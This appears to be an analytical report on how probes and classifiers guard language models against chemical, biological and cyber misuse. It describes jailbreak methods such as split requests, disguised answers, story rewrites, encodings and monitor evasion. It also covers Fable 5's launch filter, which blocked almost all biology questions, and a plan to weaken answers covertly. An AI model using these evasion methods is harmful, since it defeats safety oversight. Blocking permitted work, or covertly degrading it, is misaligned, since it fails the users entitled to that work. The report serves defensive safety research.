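Defenses can perform much worse when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each prompt injection defense with the most successful adaptive one and found a smaller gap. On a small Qwen3 model, these attacks succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when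 static and 41.8% when adaptive. On Llama 3.1, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks than for the static ones.

Researchers define "adaptive" differently. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) reserves the word for attackers who use knowledge of the monitor. Merely rewording a request after the model refuses does not count, because the attacker is adapting to the model rather than the monitor. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applies a similar standard to its own measurements, which, with one stated exception, all come from attackers who know which defense they face. Few tests of probes meet that standard.

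A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is weaker evidence that there is none, because its value depends on how skilled the attackers were, what they knew and how long they tried.

### Split requests and disguised answers

In further testing of the original Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text and has the model put them together. The input classifier may not flag any of the pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, so a classifier without access to the prompt may label it harmless. An attacker can combine the two.

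An exchange classifier makes both attacks harder because it evaluates the answer together with the prompt. A scattered request often becomes recognizable once the model starts to respond, since the response has to combine the pieces. A disguised answer is easier to interpret alongside the prompt that set up the disguise. The classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing answer in batches of tokens, each time including the whole preceding conversation.

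A probe on the guarded model gets this context automatically through the activations. To write a useful answer in disguise, the model has to keep track of what it is really describing, so its activations may reflect the hidden meaning even where the words don't. This is a good reason to expect probes to help against disguises, though a linear probe may not be able to pick up the signal.

These attacks also give the attacker less accurate answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack that split the request and disguised the answer, and to 49% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

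Such losses matter most in a long task, where errors accumulate. If a task needs five correct answers in a row and the errors are independent, a model that is right 74.2% of the time completes it in 22% of cases. At 49% accuracy it does so in about 3% of cases, and at 32.3% in fewer than one in 200. (Exam questions are only a rough stand-in for practical instructions, so these figures illustrate the effect rather than estimate it.)

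The large difference in accuracy loss between the two attacks is less reassuring, because it suggests that an attacker can look for other disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expect that attackers could find them, so they changed the classifiers instead of relying on the loss of accuracy for protection.

### The bounty program

To test the new designs, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid outsiders to attack them, with operational support from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs. Participants received access to the guarded model and eight questions related to CBRN weapons. They had to find a universal jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to all eight. The payout grew with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round.

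Language models graded the answers. For each question, the researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards and used them to write a rubric, a list of the key information that a detailed answer contains. A participant's answer passed if it met at least half as many rubric points as the unguarded model's. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

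This grading accounts for attacks that degrade the model's answers, since a jailbreak that leaves the model too confused to give details gets no credit. But the rubric comes from what an unguarded model wrote, so a high score shows only that an answer contains similar details, which might not work in practice. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary. An attack that fully answered five questions would not count as high-risk, though it might be dangerous.

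The table shows results for four safeguards. Attempts are queries sent by participants whose classifier refusal rate was above 5%, a filter meant to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes.

| Safeguard | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
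| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design were universal jailbreaks, meaning they got answers to all eight questions, as was one of the two on the exchange classifier. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade or the production system, so the one serious attack on the production system must have got answers to six or seven questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system, according to its usage logs. They averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so some participants probably automated part of the work.

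### What one vulnerability can show

The production system has the lowest rate in the table, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but its rate is based on a single discovery. The intervals in the last column, which are not from the paper, show the uncertainty from such small counts. They assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. One discovery is compatible with a true average of about 0.025 to 5.6 discoveries. Dividing by 198,000 attempts gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.0187.

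The result favors the production system, but luck could explain it. The system might be far better than the oldest one or no better at all. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. That chance rises to about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the oldest system's rate.

Evidence that the probe itself improved robustness is weaker still. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade together had seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 attempts. At that rate, a system would have 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The production system's result is therefore what one would expect if adding the probe had made no difference to robustness. The probe would still be useful in that case, since it greatly reduced the computation needed.

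The case for judging prompts and answers together is somewhat better. All three newer systems do this, and they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% to 5% of the time. But the exchange classifier also used a larger language model to judge answers than the older output classifier did, and this alone might have caught more attacks.

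More testing would narrow the production system's interval. If participants had made twice as many attempts on that system and found two vulnerabilities, the upper end of the interval would have been just below the oldest system's rate. For the upper end to fall just below the two-stage cascade's rate, they would have needed about 2.6 million attempts, with 13 vulnerabilities found.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because the attempts are not independent. A participant may send thousands of queries to develop one strategy, and a few skilled people may account for most of the discoveries. The result of a given round could depend more on whether one of them took part than on the number of queries.

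The time needed to find an attack doesn't settle the question either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that the attack on the production system took 30 hours and that no other system had a longer minimum discovery time. But the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be found sooner than a single attack, even if all are equally difficult to find. The average discovery time for the two-stage cascade was slightly longer, at 33 hours, and the universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants reported these times themselves.

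The rounds also differed in ways that affect the rates. Before testing the two-stage cascade and the production system, the researchers:

- replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and their rubrics for practice;
- raised the top payout to $35,000, with a bonus for especially detailed answers;
- paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions;
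- replaced limited API credits with access that used no credits.

Practice material and higher payouts should have made the later attackers more effective, so the older systems may look better than they were. Unlimited access could have the opposite effect, because participants may send more queries for each discovery, which lowers the rate of discoveries per thousand queries without making the system more secure. The new questions could have shifted the comparison in either direction.

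The guarded models changed as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this much affects their comparison of the two oldest systems, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. This is plausible, but the table doesn't have the data to test it, since the only two systems that guarded the same model had almost the same rate.

### Jailbreaks found outside the program

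A bounty program can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage cascade without finding one. Experts working outside the program then found several, although they needed automated tools and, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, substantial effort. Participants in the program made about a third as many attempts on the production system, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak for it is weak evidence that none exists.

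Something similar had happened with the original design. A public challenge produced one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic, and participants in the later bounty program found four in a new implementation of the same design. A statement that nobody has broken a system describes only the attempts made so far, and it becomes less informative when new people start looking or the same people get better tools.

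Government testers have had similar success. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though some systems had become much harder to break. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute member Davies (2025), says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

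Davies attributes such gains to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. Across the models tested, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Protection also varied by subject. In one comparison, finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The figures are for complete systems, so they do not measure how much any one safeguard contributed.

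The time it takes to break a safeguard is a more useful measure than whether it can be broken. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop most casual attackers and give the developer a chance to notice the attempts. It offers less protection if the expert then shares the jailbreak, because the next person can copy it in minutes.

### Cyberattacks rewritten as stories

The bounty results describe complete systems, so they don't show how well a probe resists attacks by itself. Kramár and colleagues tested individual probes, but on prompts about cyberattacks. In the first test, they disguised harmful requests with publicly known jailbreak methods, which gave 17,108 prompts. In the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as a natural part of a story, which gave 431 prompts. Another model checked that the responses to the stories were still harmful by comparing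 them with the answers that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original requests.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector missed. The first row is for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work.

| Detector | Undisguised requests | Known jailbreaks | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
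| Same design, scored by its highest single tokens | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe missed only 2.41% of the known jailbreaks, a lower rate than for undisguised requests, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks of this kind. Perhaps this is because many known methods leave the harmful request intact and surround it with text that also looks suspicious. A story changes the wording of the request itself, and the probe missed 42.46% of requests disguised this way. Testing only the known methods would have missed this weakness.

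With 431 stories, chance could move the 42.46% figure by about five percentage points in either direction, much less than the gap between the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash did worse than the probe on known jailbreaks but missed only half as many stories. Because the better detector depends on the disguise, these results are evidence against a general claim that probes are harder to deceive than external classifiers.

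How a probe combines scores also matters. The second probe in the table has the same structure and training method as the first, but it uses the highest score from each of its attention heads instead of averaging over windows of ten tokens. It missed 22.97% of the stories, fewer than the first probe did. The first may have missed more because a story spreads signs of harm thinly, and averaging them with neutral words hides them. However, the second probe wrongly flagged 12.75% of short, harmless questions about computer security, compared with 6.71% for the first.

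A stricter limit on false alarms makes the problem worse. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold again, this time giving missed attacks one fifth of their previous weight. The selected probe's false positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, but it now missed 69.61% of the stories. Its miss rate for known jailbreaks also rose, to 7.67%.

The paper calls the stories "adaptive red teaming", but the final set involved little adaptation. The rewriting model made one attempt at each request and got no feedback from the detector. Kramár and colleagues had first built a more elaborate attacker, which had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If *M* of the *N* first attempts at a request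 succeeded, the chance of at least one success in *T* independent attempts is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^T$$

If 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeeded, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Averaged over all the requests, independent attempts worked better than the attacker with feedback for every number of turns above one, so the researchers dropped the feedback. They still used an automated search to improve the rewriting model's general instructions, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

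This result shows that the automated attacker made poor use of feedback. Feedback could still help people who attack models by hand, since they may learn much more from a failure. The formula also shows why 42.46% is not an upper limit. That figure is for one story per request, and an attacker whose first story fails can write another.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their probes score only prompts, though. A probe that also scores the answer could still catch an attack framed as a story when the model starts giving technical detail. Nobody has published the same test for chemistry or biology, so it is unclear how much scoring the answer would help there.

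### Encoded text

An attacker can also encode a request so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. In a test with Llama 3.1, He and colleagues used requests about biological harm in five encodings.

Four kinds of probe had an AUROC between 57% and 67% on the original model, which couldn't read the encodings. The researchers then taught the model each encoding by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on ordinary conversations and examples of how the encoding works. They didn't retrain the probes, which had learned from plain text on the original model. The AUROC rose to between 96% and 99%, close to the 99.90% that the Top-K probe reached on plain text.

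The probes must therefore respond to something that the model represents in a similar way whether or not the text is encoded. They also stayed usable after the model's weights changed. This matters for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer who teaches a model a private code does not automatically escape the probe.

The scores are somewhat less impressive than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports an AUROC of "over 98.85%", but the Top-K probe exceeded that figure on only one of the five encodings and scored as low as 97.07%. These scores are also ordinary AUROC, so a small drop from 99.90% could correspond to a much larger drop in performance at the thresholds a public service would use.

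He and colleagues describe the probe as robust under "adaptive obfuscation", but they chose the encodings in advance. An adaptive attacker would try many encodings and keep any that the model could decode but the probe missed. Five encodings are too few to rule out that such an encoding exists. The test also compares the model only before and after training. A model that has only partly learned an encoding might decode enough to be useful while giving the probe a weaker signal.

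### Attackers who know about the probe

He et al. call their threat model "largely static" because their tests included no attacker who knew about the probe and shaped text to lower its score. Such an attacker could exploit the features that reduce false alarms. For example, averaging over many tokens may hide harmful text that is spread in small amounts between harmless passages.

Attackers can evade activation monitors under some conditions, and how often they succeed depends on the model and on what the probe has learned. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that score the beginning of an answer on two small open models. Against attacks selected for their low probe scores, the probe on a Llama model still caught 65%, while the probe on a Mistral model caught none. The Mistral probe was trained for one kind of attack, and the paper concludes that a defense against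 adaptive attackers would need a general-purpose probe or an additional check on the prompt.

In the same paper, the Llama probe stopped every attempt at another kind of attack, but this catch rate was misleading because the probe also stopped every harmless text with a similar opening. It was reacting to the style of the opening rather than to harm. An adaptive test therefore needs harmless texts that resemble the new attacks, because a false positive rate measured on older texts may no longer apply.

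These results give little direct support to Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool. The bounty program tested a probe and an external classifier together, so either could have been responsible for blocking an attack. The story test's results were unfavorable to the selected probe, although the test concerned cyberattacks and a different design. The encoding test fits the argument better, but nobody in it was trying to fool the probe.

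An attacker's ability to adapt also depends on their access to the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep the probe's weights and scores secret, so an outsider learns only whether an answer was stopped. If the probe is part of a cascade, the outsider may not know which stage stopped the answer. Someone who downloads an open model can inspect all its activations and measure the effect of every change, but they have little reason to deceive a probe because they can run the model without one.

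## Evidence from systems in public use

Tests with recorded attacks and paid attackers measure how a safeguard handles people who are trying to defeat it. In public use, almost no one is trying to do that, and the outcome also depends on the developer's rules and on the software that connects the safeguard to the model. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, and little of it separates the probe's effect from the effects of the other components.

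### A month of Claude traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' production system uses a probe to screen every exchange and an external classifier to check the suspicious ones. The researchers ran it in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused in live use.

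The second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. Refusing everything above the probe's threshold would have blocked 110 times as many exchanges, so the probe could not have worked alone at this setting.

The refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured for the original Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. The 2026 paper also gives rates for the three other systems it tested, and they make the probe's part in the improvement look smaller:

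| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers, early 2025 | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Newer version of the same design | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

Refusals fell by 3,300 per million exchanges between the first row and the last. The system in the second row, which still used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, already refused 3,070 fewer per million than the first. The production system refuses 120 to 140 more exchanges per million than the two intermediate systems.

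The probe may have caused the increase. In the laboratory it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, and its score makes up 55% of the final decision. But the systems protected different Claude models, whose users may have asked different things, so the comparison does not establish the cause. The increase is also small compared with the saving in computation, since the production system needs about an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe.

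A shadow deployment cannot show how people respond to a refusal. For example, a chemist with a legitimate question might rephrase it and be refused again, or an attacker might learn something from the refusal. A shadow deployment also cannot measure how many attacks the probe missed, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the month's traffic contained.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false positive rate

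A refusal rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together. If *h* is the share of traffic that is harmful, the refusal rate *R* is

$$R = h \times \text{TPR} + (1-h) \times \text{FPR}$$

Suppose a system catches 90% of harmful exchanges and refuses 500 exchanges per million. If ten exchanges per million are harmful, nine of the refusals are correct and 491 are mistakes. If 400 per million are harmful, 360 are correct and 140 are mistakes. The refusal rate is 0.05% in both cases, but the false positive rate is about 0.049% in the first and 0.014% in the second. Someone has to review a sample of the refused exchanges to tell the cases apart.

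As long as harmful traffic is rare, the false positive rate over all traffic cannot be much higher than the refusal rate of 0.05%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore treat the drop in the refusal rate since 2025 as a reduction in false positives. This is reasonable, because a drop this large would otherwise require far fewer attacks or a large loss of detection, and their tests with paid attackers showed no sign of such a loss.

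But an average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate for one group. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry and that all 500 refusals fall among them, so that the system refuses 5% of exchanges on these subjects. A researcher who has 20 such exchanges a day would meet one refusal a day on average, while a lawyer or a programmer might never see one. A safeguard against chemical and biological weapons will almost inevitably concentrate its refusals in these subjects to some degree.

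The paper suggests reducing mistaken refusals by training the classifier on data that better resemble real traffic and on synthetic examples that show where the intended boundary lies. Anthropic used such synthetic examples in 2026, after drawing the boundary for a new model very broadly.

### Blocked biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It offers selected partners the same model, with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same classifiers against weapons-related requests as Anthropic's other recent models, plus new ones that respond to whole topics, including biology and chemistry.

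When one of the new classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and at launch the older model was Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model through its API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback. A false alarm disrupts the user less with a fallback than with a refusal, because the user still gets an answer, so an AI company can accept more false alarms.

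Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a fallback. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

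pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash among AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. (Much of the early anger concerned a different safeguard, which was to weaken answers about building AI models without telling the user. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within days.) The complaints about biology continued into the summer. As Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reported, users described harmless requests that tripped the safeguards and sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. One observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

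The scientists' case is stronger than these anecdotes suggest, and much of it appears in Anthropic's own post. Researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks work with pathogens and toxins therefore blocks much medical research, often by people who could make the best use of a more capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

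The company bases its case on what the model can do. In one exercise described in the System Card, six teams of biologists and specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan the defense of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the task was defensive, but the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise.

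Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 remained below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. In August it added that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere. A capable attacker can also present dangerous work as ordinary research, so the company argued that a narrow filter would have been unsafe. Without a broad filter, it would have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

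This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's preference for a broad, temporary filter over no release. But it does not show that the filter had to cover elementary questions, and the company's later revision suggests that it did not need to.

### The August revision

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (its written rules) to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%.

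Users could now expect Fable 5 to help them interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve good or harmful ends, still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. These requests include work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

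If the old and new classifiers judged the same requests, an 85% drop means that the new one allows at least 85% of the requests the old one blocked. Under the company's revised rules, then, most of what it blocked at launch did not need blocking. This supports the complaints that the old classifier was too broad, although a few of the newly allowed requests may be harmful and missed by the new classifier.

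The 85% is a change in the number of fallbacks, so it gives neither the old nor the new FPR. To measure an FPR, a tester has to send requests already known to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the outside tester seconds0, did this with academic multiple-choice questions and used Opus 4.8 as a control. Such a test counts only false positives, but its results can soon become outdated because, as seconds0 warns, Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. Results from before August therefore do not describe the revised version.

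Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't give a true positive rate for either version. The new classifier could block 85% less because it is much better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, or only because it is more lenient. The rewritten rules and new training data make the first explanation plausible, and publishing the true positive rate for both versions would test it.

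More accurate classifiers cannot fully resolve the dispute. Anthropic defines a false positive as an alarm on content outside the restricted scope. A vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus falls inside that scope, so Anthropic counts blocking it as correct, even though the researcher sees it as a mistake. Even a perfect classifier would block the question unless the rule changed or there were a way to establish who was asking.

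Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program checks who users are and gives approved professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify.

### Whether Fable 5's biology safeguards use a probe

Anthropic has confirmed that Fable 5 uses a probe against cyberattacks. The System Card describes a two-stage cascade like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a probe as the first stage. The company weighted the training data toward long agentic tasks.

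The card includes one result for this safeguard, from a test of the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. The safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The test did not involve anyone trying to evade the safeguard, so the high catch rate is weak evidence of how it would perform against adaptive attackers. The delay is more informative, because an agent can do a lot of work in 27 turns. On long tasks, the number of turns before a flag may matter more than the number of tokens.

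Anthropic's descriptions are less specific for biology. The card's account of the new safeguards and its summary of chemical and biological risk refer only to "classifiers". The August post does not mention probes and calls the classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems", which fits an external classifier better than a probe.

A probe is nonetheless likely to be involved, although the available evidence does not confirm it. Anthropic had already built such a cascade against CBRN misuse for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it used the same design against cyberattacks on Fable 5 itself. Understanding AI used two of Anthropic's papers to explain how Fable 5's filters work, and reported that the company had introduced its current system earlier in 2026.

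The dispute is poor evidence for or against probes. Even if a probe screens Fable 5's biology traffic, the blocks at launch resulted from rules that restricted almost all of biology. Any type of detector trained on those rules would have learned to block harmless questions.

### Traffic that bypassed the classifiers

A classifier can detect misuse only in the traffic that reaches it. During development, Anthropic's researchers found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and in 2026 the company disclosed a much larger failure of this kind.

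In a risk report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors use these platforms to chat with models and rate their answers, which helps the company train and test the models. About 50,000 people had access during the 11 months, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

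The cause was a setting intended for internal use that turned off both the blocking of harmful exchanges and the logging of flagged exchanges. Without the logs, reviewers would not see any alarms and could find harmful conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors hired and vetted the people on these platforms, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have gotten a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

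After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards, leaving 62. The company fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report carried by Webull.

This result is partly reassuring. The review used a prompted external classifier, so it could miss what such classifiers miss. It examined the users' messages, and a disguised request may look harmless until someone reads the answer. A later review also cannot undo any help that a person has already received.

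Anthropic's classifiers never judged these exchanges, so the gap is not evidence of how accurate they are. It does show that a measured catch rate means little unless we also know how much traffic the safeguard covers. If a classifier catches 99% of the attacks it screens but 2% of all attacks arrive through an unmonitored route, it catches about 97% overall, and none from an attacker who knows the route and uses it.

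Anthropic's main concern was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The blogger thezvi (2026) agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and argued that a person who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. The post also describes a second case from Anthropic's report, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with limited availability. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

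A probe is less exposed to this kind of failure in one respect, because its input exists wherever the model runs. But software still has to compute the score, compare it with the threshold and act on the result. A setting that makes the system ignore alarms would disable a probe as easily as it would disable an external classifier.

### Five cases in which the purpose stayed unclear

A classifier has to judge suspicious exchanges whose purpose may be unclear even after a long investigation. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases of possible biological misuse, all involving working scientists whom the company did not accuse of intending harm. The company's investigators had account records, network data and in some cases weeks of conversation, which is far more information than a probe has.

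| Work in question | What the classifiers did | Why the purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would alter a virus | Blocked the requests | The research could improve vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The application looked civilian, but the planned site was a military institute. |
| Plans for experiments on how a virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to older, weaker models | The results could help scientists recognize a natural pandemic threat or help someone create one. |
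| A grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Let the work through | The plan focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. |
| A catalog of animal venoms and a tool for redesigning their components | Let most of the work through | The stated goal was painkillers and other medicines, but the tool could also produce harmful compounds. |
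| The redesign of toxins for a national research program | Let most of the work through | The researcher described mainly medical aims but asked Claude to keep progress reports vague. |

In all five cases, people reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, often through resellers or anonymous accounts. This counts against them, but does not show what their research was for. A scientist in such a region seeking help with an ordinary vaccine project would have to hide in the same way. Someone might also keep work on a toxin secret to protect either a weapons program or an unpublished discovery.

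Scientists may not know that their own work serves a weapons program. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet program that developed biological weapons while most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a researcher sincerely describes a project as defensive, but only the program's leaders know its real purpose, neither probes nor other classifiers can detect that purpose, because it is not in the conversation or the model's activations.

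The first two cases give some evidence that classifiers work on the material they cover. In the second, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help. The company concluded that its classifiers were strong enough to keep such work away from its better models. However, two cases are limited evidence, and the report would not include a misuser whom both the classifiers and the investigators missed.

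Blocking also moved some users elsewhere. In the first case, the requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developers set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The developers regained access within days of Anthropic's bans. A determined group can thus work around a block on one company's model that a scientist who follows the rules has to accept. The block can still help, because the alternative may be less capable, but the benefit depends on what other developers allow.

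In the last three cases, the classifiers mostly behaved as Anthropic intended. It designed them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds or on a weakened virus. In the third case, the user drafted the whole application in about an hour with Opus 5, the model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers fire. Such a fallback limits the help a user gets only to the extent that the second model is less capable or has effective safeguards of its own.

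Anthropic concluded from these cases that where highly technical work is dual-use, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It argues that developers also need information about accounts and institutions, stored data for investigating misuse, and special access for verified users. Anthropic already runs a program that this argument supports, and it selected the cases because they were notable. But the argument holds even without these cases, because two people with opposite aims can send the same request.

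The cases do not show how common such work is. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Even in this highly selected group, blocking everyone would have stopped mostly legitimate work.

### What developers disclose

Google has confirmed that it uses probes in Gemini, but for cyber misuse. The Google DeepMind study by Kramár and colleagues covers users' prompts, so it doesn't show how a streaming probe for chemistry or biology performs in public use.

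OpenAI described a two-stage biology safeguard in 2025. As quoted by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the first stage is "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the content that the first one selects. It is unclear from the quoted description whether the first stage reads the guarded model's activations. The first stage also differs from Anthropic's, which detects attempts at misuse rather than a topic.

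A topic filter is a sensible first stage because a harmless biology question that it flags only goes on to a second check. Under Fable 5's launch safeguards, the topic came close to determining the final decision. The outcry over that design illustrates why the second stage matters, whichever kind of detector comes first.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 again describes additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for the version in general use. Outsiders have little way to check the company's judgment of the underlying danger. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review recommends one, partly because Anthropic relies largely on subjective evidence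 and has become less confident in its conclusions.

Independent testers could also help by reviewing a sample of the exchanges that a safeguard flags. They could then use the refusal rate to estimate the FPR. Privacy makes this difficult because the sample would consist of real users' conversations, some of which would contain confidential research.

For its most capable models, Anthropic has relied more on restricting access. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company provides that model to vetted organizations because its skills in biology and cybersecurity could be used for both good and harm. Life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through the verification program. In the September threat report, Anthropic had called programs for trusted users the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.
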